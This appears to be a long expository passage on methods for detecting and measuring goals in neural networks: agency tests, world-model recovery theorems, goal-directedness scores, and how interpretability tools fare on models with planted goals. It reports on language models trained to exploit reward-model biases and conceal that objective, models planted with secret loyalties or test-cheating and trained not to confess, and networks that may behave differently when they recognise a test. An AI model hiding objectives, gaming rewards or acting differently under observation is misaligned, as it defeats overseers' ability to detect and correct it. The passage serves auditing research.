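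Success is harder to interpret, because a network that collects all three cheeses may have combined the goals or may have met similar combinations in training. The investigator should check the training records for such combinations, and choose pairs of goals for which the best route to both overlaps little with the route to either one alone.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions in each situation, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would do nothing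 different if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse tries to step left or right, but 25% of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to step right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to step left, the probability is 0.3.

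Now suppose the investigator can change where the cheese usually is, and can also change the ice so that it carries the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. The best step is then:

| | Cheese on the right 90% of the time | Cheese on the left 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ice reverses 25% of steps | Right | Left |
| Ice reverses 75% of steps | Left | Right |

A mouse with a habit of stepping right makes the best choice in two of the four cases. A mouse that always steps towards the side more likely to have cheese also gets two right, but it fails in a different pair, the cases where the ice usually reverses its steps. A mouse that works out the consequences of each step gets all four right. A mouse that had practised all four cases and learned a separate habit for each would also get them all right, so at least some of the changes should be new to the network.

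The mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account when it chooses a policy from changes that happen later, without its knowledge. The second kind can serve as a control. If the mouse changes its first step when it could not have known about the new ice, something other than the consequences of its actions must have caused the different step.

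This requirement excludes many systems that people would call goal-directed. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks trained by reward. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the finished network, with frozen weights, generally doesn't.

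That warning seems too hasty for networks that can read about a change or observe it in their input. If a prompt describes reversed ice and the model's first step takes it into account, the frozen weights evidently contain a way of computing actions from their effects. But the warning applies well to small game-playing networks. Such an agent may appear to have the exit as its goal because training selected for reaching it, while responding only to walls and openings.

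### Recovering a world model from choices

An agent's responses to changed goals can also reveal how it expects the world to behave. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can choose a sufficiently capable agent's goals can reconstruct a model of its environment from its actions alone.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′ is fixed and doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

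A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences, any of which would do. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n greater than 1. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability P, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)P, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem then guarantees that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of each probability p, with

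|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the investigator wants to know how likely a maze agent thinks it is that stepping north from an icy square takes it north. She offers a goal that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Press a red button, then try the step N times and succeed at most k times.
- Press a blue button, then try the step N times and succeed more than k times.

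Between tries, the agent has to return to the icy square. She only needs to see which button it presses, because that shows which way it has chosen. She starts with a small k and raises it until the agent switches from blue to red.

If the true probability is 0.8 and N is 10, "more than 7 successes" has a probability of 0.68 and "at most 7" has 0.32, so an ideal agent presses blue at k = 7. At k = 8, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, so it presses red. The switch at 8 gives an estimate of 8/10 = 0.8. A poor agent can switch only a little too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.6, for example, it could switch at 7, 8 or 9. It couldn't press red at k = 6, because red would succeed only 12% of the time, which is less than 40% of blue's 88%.

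The error bound comes from the same comparison. Let X be the number of successes and k\* the value of k at which the agent switches. Its choices on either side of the switch imply that P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), so k\* can't be far out in either tail. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then gives |k\* − Np| ≤ √[Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)]. Dividing by N bounds the error in the estimate. A goal with N tries has depth n = 2N + 1.

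For an agent that can handle 100 tries, the goals have depth 201. If p is 0.8 and the failure rate is 0.1, the bound is √[2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (200 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.042, so the estimate must lie between about 0.76 and 0.84. Other cases show what the bound depends on:

| True probability | Tries | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
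| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0033 |

An agent that does a tenth as well as the best possible one must still have accurate information about its surroundings if it can sustain that performance on long enough goals. But in the last row, the possible error is more than three times the probability. An agent could be very competent by this standard and still treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling through a trapdoor as zero.

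### How a model can be recoverable but not readable

The maze agent need not represent the number 0.8 anywhere. Its network might have learned a separate tendency for each pair of values N and k, with the tendencies switching from blue to red at about four-fifths of N. A probe might then find nothing that corresponds to the probability, but the investigator could still calculate it from the agent's choices.

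Richens and colleagues point out that the information must be in the activations in some sense, because the network computes its policy from them. But no single run has to contain the whole model. Each question about buttons concerns one step from one square, so the agent needs only enough information to answer that question. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Raising k one step at a time to 100 for each combination would take up to 200,000 questions, while repeatedly halving the range of possible switch points would take about 14,000. The investigator assembles the answers into a world model, but the agent may never do so. Similarly, some language models seem to gather a box's contents only when a text asks about that box.

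The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses such a model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and their experiment doesn't help settle the question. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement in an environment of the size just described, then ran a simplified version of the procedure. Each agent explicitly learned a world model and planned with it, although the procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure can recover a model known to exist, not whether agents without an explicit model have an implicit one.

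It recovered them fairly well. With the procedure's depth setting at 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The theorem's guarantee is worthless for these agents because each failed completely on some goals, so the procedure can work well outside the conditions of the proof. Raising the depth setting above about 100 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. Training on 10,000 steps allows roughly 100 tries of each action in each state, and a frequency counted from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03 when the true probability is 0.2.

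The procedure could also help find an agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, asking the same questions recovers that model, even if it is inaccurate. An investigator could then compare the recovered model with the agent's real surroundings and predict where the agent will go wrong.

### Agents the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent puts no limits on the transition probabilities. To act perfectly, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. Whatever it chooses, it could be in a world where all actions have the same effects and it breaks ties in some fixed way. Those shared effects could have any probabilities.

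The procedure requires an agent that accepts new goals, which is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for a lasting goal. The maze agents always head for an exit, so nobody can offer them a choice between buttons. The proof also assumes that the investigator knows which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems: planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure infers a world model from a policy and a goal. If a network has a preference for blue that the investigator doesn't know about, it may press the blue button for reasons unrelated to ice, and the recovered probability will be wrong.

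The proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as most real agents do, and few agents are equally reliable at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit short of 100% as goals get deeper without end. Their proof covers deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. This restriction matters because an agent needs some kind of memory to count its tries on the ice.

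Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online might have to understand the login page perfectly and could be wrong about most other pages without ever failing. If the agent is reliable on goals that depend only on one transition, with a failure rate below 0.5, the error in the estimate for that transition is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ),

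where n is the number of tries. With 100 tries, p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.026, compared with 0.042 from the earlier theorem. But the second term doesn't shrink with more tries, so at 1,000 tries it is the worse of the two bounds, 0.021 against 0.013. The certification procedure also needs the true probability as an input, since it checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can confirm that an agent understands a login page that the investigator already understands.

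Changing an agent's world can reveal knowledge that changing its goal misses, because adapting to a new goal requires less knowledge. An agent could pursue any goal perfectly by knowing that two symptoms usually appear together, without knowing which one causes the other. If someone suppressed one symptom, the agent would need to know which causes which to predict the other. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor treating two diseases that an investigator can't observe directly. The investigator can learn how common the diseases are, and which one causes the other, by curing one throughout a population and watching how the doctor's choice of treatment changes.

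### Scoring how goal-directed behaviour is

The tests so far check whether behaviour changes in the right direction. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of how strongly behaviour points towards a particular goal. It follows Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

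The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which scores outcomes. Agents differ in skill, so the method considers every average score that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each one, it takes the policy that achieves this average while being as random as possible in all other respects. These policies are the predictions of the hypothesis that the agent pursues U with some level of skill. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the accuracy of the best prediction minus the accuracy of random guessing:

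MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[Σ (ln π′(d | x) − ln(1/m))].

Here π is the agent's actual policy and π′ is one of the predictions. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, d is the option it takes given the information x, and m is the number of options it has. E is the average over what the agent does.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8. Its average accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always goes towards the cheese, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, because more choices can provide more evidence of a goal.

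A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese that often is as unlikely to be an accident as approaching it that often. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. The sign would matter a great deal to an overseer checking whether an assistant was promoting or undermining its user's interests.

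When nobody knows what the goal might be, the method can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. For example, an investigator may suspect that a video recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The search can find only goals in the class, and the usual classes leave some goals out. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and always turns the same way at both, left in half its runs and right in the other half. Rewards that depend only on the current junction and turn can't express this goal. Left-left and right-right together contain the same four turns as left-right and right-left, so the two pairs of routes have the same total reward, and the consistent routes can't both earn more than the inconsistent ones. If the investigator's model also leaves out the earlier turn, it can predict the second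 turn no better than chance, and MEG is 0 even though the agent always follows its rule.

Abel and Ho discuss a general version of this limit. For any finite environment of the kind reinforcement learning usually assumes, there is a way to divide behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based on the current state can reproduce.

### What behaviour leaves open

Several candidate goals can get a perfect score. If an agent has seen only red doors, "reach a door" and "reach something red" get the same score, and more mazes with red doors would only make both look better supported. Richens and colleagues note that fully working out a reward in inverse reinforcement learning also requires knowing the best behaviour in several environments.

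Some goals would be impossible to tell apart in any environment. For example, doubling every number in a utility function does not change what the agent does. Abel and Ho also describe reward shaping, in which an agent gets extra rewards for progress and equal penalties for slipping back. Suppose each square has a score Φ and each step earns the change in Φ. Every route between the same two squares then earns the same total extra reward, Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the scores in between cancel. An agent rewarded for progress as well as arrival will therefore choose the same routes as one rewarded only for arrival.

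The two goals always lead to the same actions, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to edit the agent. If the network computes progress at every square, redirecting it could require changes across the whole board, even though it behaves as if it had a single destination.

Poor results are also ambiguous because they can reflect either weak motivation or limited ability. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time might be only moderately interested in cheese, or it might be desperate for cheese but have a bad sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this by estimating a system's abilities separately, then calculating how well it would do if it used them fully. If a separate test showed that the mouse can identify the right direction only 80% of the time,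 it would already be using all its ability. If it can do so every time, something else must be drawing it away in the other 20% of cases. The separate test has to give the mouse a reason to try, or a low score could again reflect either motivation or ability.

A network might also recognise when it is being tested, and pursue one goal in tests and another elsewhere. Tests it can recognise would not reveal this, however many are run. An investigator can reduce the risk by taking records of ordinary tasks and changing only the fact she is interested in. She can also train a classifier to tell the altered tasks from the unaltered ones using everything except that fact. If the classifier succeeds, the network might be able to tell them apart too. Failure gives her only some reassurance, because a capable network may notice clues that a simple classifier misses.

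### Whether goals are there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that these difficulties arise because nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, every measurement depends on the investigator's model of what goals and agents are. The score measures how well that model fits the system, and other models might fit equally well.

Some objections to behavioural measures concern strange cases. If a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, one could describe every mouse as pursuing the black hole perfectly, even one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that a system scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect. A score of 0 here means that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal, so the investigator needs a situation in which the mouse's choices affect whether it reaches the goal.

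A harder objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Each description can be refined endlessly, and no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. The best reply is that an investigator rarely needs to. An overseer of the purchasing assistant has to know whether it would favour its usual supplier at a higher price, and can test that without deciding whether it wants that supplier or familiar names in general. The test result doesn't depend on the observer, even though the description of the goal may.

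Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seems to be a real obstacle for an exact measure. Tests that change the task can partly avoid it. The investigator can replace one mouse with a scripted one and vary its behaviour, though the result then holds only for the scripts she tried.

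Rajcic and Søgaard first object to tests inside a network because different mechanisms can carry out the same goal, so a probe that detects a goal in one network may fail in another. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable test. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

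The experiment gives good reason to distrust raw weights, but only weak support for that conclusion. In a linear network with more than one layer, very different weights can do the same thing. Multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by −1 and then by −6. A probe given those weights from two networks may find no pattern, even though multiplying the layers together gives 6 in both. The probes also had no data from the networks running. Activation patching and the other causal methods look for a mechanism in one network at a time, so they don't require every network to have the same one.

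Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal may lie partly outside the network. If a mouse has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, nothing inside it has to refer to cheese. That is true, but an investigator who found "yellow" would have learned something more useful than "cheese", because she could predict that the mouse will run to a lemon. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task without representing a specific goal. This is a reason not to look only for a single place where the goal is stored, but it leaves open whether altering those cells could redirect a mouse.

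They propose observing agents in realistic simulations without first attributing goals to them, and studying features of their behavior such as persistence. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if investigators state their assumptions, and they admit that a simulation can go out of date as people find new uses for AI systems. A simulation also needs deliberate changes of the kind described above. An assistant that keeps ordering from the same supplier for a simulated year could be acting from habit, loyalty or a sound judgement about price, and the recording won't be enough to tell which unless the price changes.

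## Checking the methods on networks with known goals, and what a failed search shows

Probes, ablations, swaps and changed tasks can all produce wrong results on an unfamiliar network. An investigator can measure how often a method is wrong by testing it on networks whose goals are known because someone put them there.

### Building the test networks

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to compile it from a program. The tool Tracr turns short programs into transformers, but most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, so they are a poor stand-in for trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to use mechanisms chosen in advance.

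They started from interchange intervention training. In this method, the researcher decides which components should hold each variable of an algorithm, and training penalises the network whenever it fails the swap test on those components.

This procedure never swaps the components without an assigned variable, so they may also affect the output. A maze network could store its destination in the assigned attention head and pass every swap test while other heads still influence where it goes. Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components had much larger effects than they should have, so they added the penalty Loss(y_b, N(b; u ← s)), where y_b is the correct output for the base input b and u is an unassigned component whose value is taken from the run on s. The penalty trains the network to keep giving the correct output for b when an unassigned component is swapped.

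A researcher could build a network with a stored goal by using this recipe and assigning the destination to one head. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card, so making dozens of test networks is practical.

Apparently no one has published test networks built to have a distributed or on-demand goal, so the designs below are suggestions. For a distributed goal, the researcher could assign the destination to 100 components in several layers. Training would reward the network for changing its destination when all 100 are swapped together, and penalise it for doing so when only one is swapped. Two complete copies of the goal would also satisfy these conditions, so she would need to check afterwards how the effect grows as she swaps more components.

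For an on-demand goal, she could use a text version of the deriving agent's task. The text gives the entrance, then a description of the walls, then a request for a move. Training would penalise the network if swapping activations at the tokens between the entrance and the request changed its destination. The network would then have to work out the destination after the request, from the entrance's tokens.

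A method that works on stored goals can fail completely on distributed ones. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied how language models infer a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet copying activations at a single position never transferred the task to another run. Transfer required changing nearly all the positions together, and adding noise at any one example position did no harm. Researchers can edit some facts in a language model by changing a single layer, so testing single-site edits on facts would not have revealed that they fail on tasks.

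### An audit of a hidden objective

The best-known test with a planted goal is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, networks that score answers during training as a substitute for human judgement. The language model also learned to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

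Training began with synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless decimal places. The model then trained on example answers that exploited these biases. Finally, reinforcement learning strengthened both the exploitation and the concealment.

The researchers kept a few biases out of the later training. If the model exploits these too, it has probably learned something like "do whatever reward models rate highly" and not just a list of habits. This test resembles giving an agent destinations it has never had before.

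In the audit, researchers tried to get the model to reveal its objective and also tried to read the objective from the model's internals. One technique made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Another had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, which did so in 11.4%. The researchers also had a sparse autoencoder trained on this model's own activations and data. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

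In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test on Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Their model also exploited the held-out biases, and it concealed its objective better than the original. Neither sampling technique worked after its final training.

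They did find a suggestive feature using a standard sparse autoencoder that hadn't been trained on this model's documents. The feature was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or told the user to vote, and on the documents describing the biases. But in the original Llama it responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's significance. They also report no intervention on it, so it could be a by-product of exploiting a bias rather than part of the cause.

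In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools attempted the original challenge. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the agents, so they may win less often on a new model.

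In all of these audits, auditors succeed by naming the objective. They can do that without learning whether the objective is stored, distributed or computed on demand, so the results are more useful for warning about a goal than for rewriting it.

### Many models with planted behaviours

A single test model can't show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in language models, including secret loyalty to Russia's interests, flattery and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised answers that confessed. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

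An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
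| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. Without the second model's prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

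Which tool worked best depended on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator discovered one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. But no internal tool helped to find a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Making the model write the user's messages exposed this in 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

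A possible reason is that the activations given to the autoencoder and the oracle came from 50 generic prompts. If the favouritism is absent until the model is talking to an Anthropic researcher, those activations would contain little trace of it. Writing the user's messages worked because it produced the query.

Some searches failed because of the investigator, not the tool. When a model cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The quality of the tool also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better method of steering towards honesty, which found about 83% to 91% of the behaviours in document-trained models. The original version had found 35% to 39%, so its failures didn't show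 that steering can't expose these behaviours.

The same investigator can also fail because the model rarely shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Only seven passed, and the study's own method worked on all of them. A test on all 13 would have mixed failures of the method with failures to plant the behaviour.

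In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a planted rule that they could check exactly. Each of their 720 small models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. The true rule used between one and four of these facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it for a reason worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens did not reliably help. Analysis suggests that these tools mostly picked up which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. Treating a destination as the goal because it is readable is the same mistake.

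### How far a planted goal resembles a natural one

Researchers usually plant a goal by briefly retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In ordinary training, a goal would probably develop alongside the network's skills, on far more varied data. Narrow retraining can therefore leave traces that ordinary training would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 retrained models. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Translating the average difference into words revealed the subject of the retraining. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced words about cooking. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's broad purpose as one that could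 only chat with the model.

The traces seem to arise because all the training examples share a subject, so the network learns to keep that subject slightly active all the time. If so, a planted goal meant to appear only on demand may be readable in every prompt. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data is not a dependable remedy. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each habit was about equally strong whichever method produced it. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the habit harder to identify in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

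The way a habit was planted mattered much more. Including it in the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real habit might arise, usually made it one of the hardest to identify. Other habits were planted by training a different model on the retrained model's ordinary answers. Activation oracles identified these second-hand habits 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for habits planted directly. The models behaved alike, so testing behaviour alone would not have predicted this difference.

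Planting a goal can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some of the Pando models had lost part of their ability to chat and wrote unnatural reasoning. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with DPO, which did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Damage to the test models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*.

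*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The evidence about realistic training suggests that success rates on planted goals probably overstate how well most tools would do on natural goals, though a tool could still do better on natural ones. Tests should at least use networks with goals planted in several ways and check that each network still has its other abilities.

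### Calculating what a failed search means

An investigator may look for a goal slot and not find one. How strongly this counts as evidence that there is no slot depends on how likely her method was to find one if it existed.

Let P be the probability she gave to a goal slot before the search. Let c be the method's catch rate, the share of networks with a goal slot in which it finds one. Let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of networks without a slot in which it reports one anyway. After a failed search, the probability of a slot is

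P(1 − c) / [P(1 − c) + (1 − P)(1 − f)].

As a hypothetical example, take P = 50% and f = 5%. With c = 90%, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. With c = 30%, it is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%, so the search has told her very little. The table also gives the probability after a successful search, Pc/[Pc + (1 − P)f]:

| Hypothetical catch rate | Chance of a slot after a failed search | Chance of a slot after a successful search |
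|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 42% | 38% | 89% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 13% | 48% | 72% |

The 42% and 13% rows use the success rates of Anthropic's pooled and single agents, though those agents were looking for an objective, not a slot. At these rates, a failed search would provide very little evidence, though a successful one would still be informative.

The catch rate is uncertain. If a method finds the planted slot in nine of ten test networks, its true catch rate could easily be as low as 56%. A failed search would then leave a 32% chance that the network has a slot. Planted slots may also be easier to find than natural ones. If an investigator thinks the catch rate on natural slots is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the average is 60%, and a failed search leaves a 30% chance of a slot.

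Trying more methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If five methods each catch 30% of slots independently, and all five fail, the chance that a slot exists falls to about 18%. If the methods always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 42%. Using five kinds of probe on the same layer at the same token is closer to the second case.

A failed search for a goal slot also gives little evidence about other arrangements. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that the network has a goal slot, a 30% chance that its goal is distributed or computed on demand, and a 20% chance that it has no goal. If a search that would find a slot 90% of the time fails, these chances become about 9%, 55% and 36%. The chance that the network has some goal has fallen only from 80% to 64%, and a distributed or on-demand goal is now the most likely explanation, so reporting that the network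 has no goal would be a serious mistake.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires separate test networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan detected social emotions in a dead fish. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If the false-alarm rate were 40% instead of 5%, a successful search by a method that catches 90% of slots would mean only a 69% chance that a slot exists. The investigator should measure this rate on networks with distributed goals as well as on random ones, because a flexible swap might redirect a distributed network through a dormant pathway and so appear to have found a slot.

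*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a real case of a failed search. A monitor could detect when a cue from an authority swayed a model's answers, but seven activation patching tests found no compact site where the cue had its effect. The paper suggests that the susceptibility is distributed and depends on context, or that the methods were too limited. Without knowing how often the methods succeed on test networks, we can't tell how much the seven failures support each explanation.

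### Reading a pattern of results

Using several kinds of test can reveal more about the arrangement than repeating one test. In the table, "readable" means that a probe succeeds on new runs and does much better than the same probe on an untrained network.

| Before the query | After the query | Ablating one component | Swapping a set together | Changed task | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable from a few components | The same | Goal lost, skills intact | A small set redirects the network | New route to the same goal | Stored goal |
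| Readable in several places | The same | Little effect | Redirects only if all the copies change | New route to the same goal | Stored goal with copies |
| Readable only from many components together | The same | Little effect | A large set redirects | Copes with familiar changes, may fail on new combinations | Distributed goal |
| Not readable | Readable from a few components | Goal lost, skills intact | A small set redirects, but only after the query | Goal changes with the cue | On-demand goal |
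| Not readable | Readable only from many components together | Little effect | A large set redirects, but only after the query | Goal changes with the cue | Goal both distributed and on demand |
| Only the next few actions readable | The same | One or two habits change | Changes single actions, not the destination | Carries on as before | Habits without a goal |

Real networks will often fall between rows of the table. For example, the Sokoban network spreads its plans to push a box down over six channels in two layers, which is more than a slot but far fewer than the summing agent's 300 components.

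In a hypothetical example, a network drives a cart around a simulated warehouse. When the cart's battery runs low, the network drives it to one of four charging bays, and the bay varies between runs. The network's owners want to know what determines the bay and whether they could send the cart elsewhere.

The investigator first blocks the usual aisle. The cart finds another way to the same bay, so it isn't just repeating a practised series of turns. When she then varies how crowded the bays are, the cart nearly always goes to the emptiest one. If she makes that bay crowded while the cart is on its way, it turns towards another.

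Next she trains probes to predict the bay. Before the battery warning, they are right 27% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Soon after the warning, a probe that reads a whole layer is right 88% of the time, compared with 31% on an untrained copy, so the warning seems to be the query. No probe on a single channel does better than 40%.

She ablates the channels one at a time, and the cart still reaches the right bay in at least 95% of runs. She also tries overwriting each channel. This method found 90% of the slots in her test networks, but it finds none here. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance of a slot, and her false-alarm rate was 5%, she should now put the chance at about 10%.

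Finally, she learns a mask that selects 40 channels and swaps them between runs with different bays. The swap has no effect before the warning, but after it the cart heads for the other run's bay, then turns back within two steps. If she repeats the swap at every step, the cart reaches that bay in 81% of runs, compared with 86% when she swaps the whole state and 4% when she swaps 40 random channels.

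This matches the fifth row, a goal that is both distributed and computed on demand. "Bay C" would be a poor description of the goal, and "the emptiest bay" is a better one. To make a lasting difference, the owners would have to change the rule that compares the bays.

The results don't show whether the 40 channels carry the chosen bay or how crowded each bay is, which later layers would use to work out the choice. The investigator could test this by closing the bay that the swap points to. If the channels carry the crowding figures, the cart should go to the bay that was second-emptiest in the run that supplied the activations. If they carry only the chosen bay, the cart should keep trying to reach the closed bay or fall back on the real crowding figures.

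The results are harder to interpret when a probe can read a goal but no swap can change it. The network may not use the information the probe reads, or copies elsewhere may be restoring it. Some of that information may also come from the probe itself rather than the network, an ambiguity that Richens and colleagues point out for world models.

A single ablation that removes the goal doesn't prove that the ablated component held it. The component might pass on the goal from somewhere else, or supply a fact that the network needs to pursue it. For example, the cart would also stop reaching the right bay if it lost the channel that detects a low battery.

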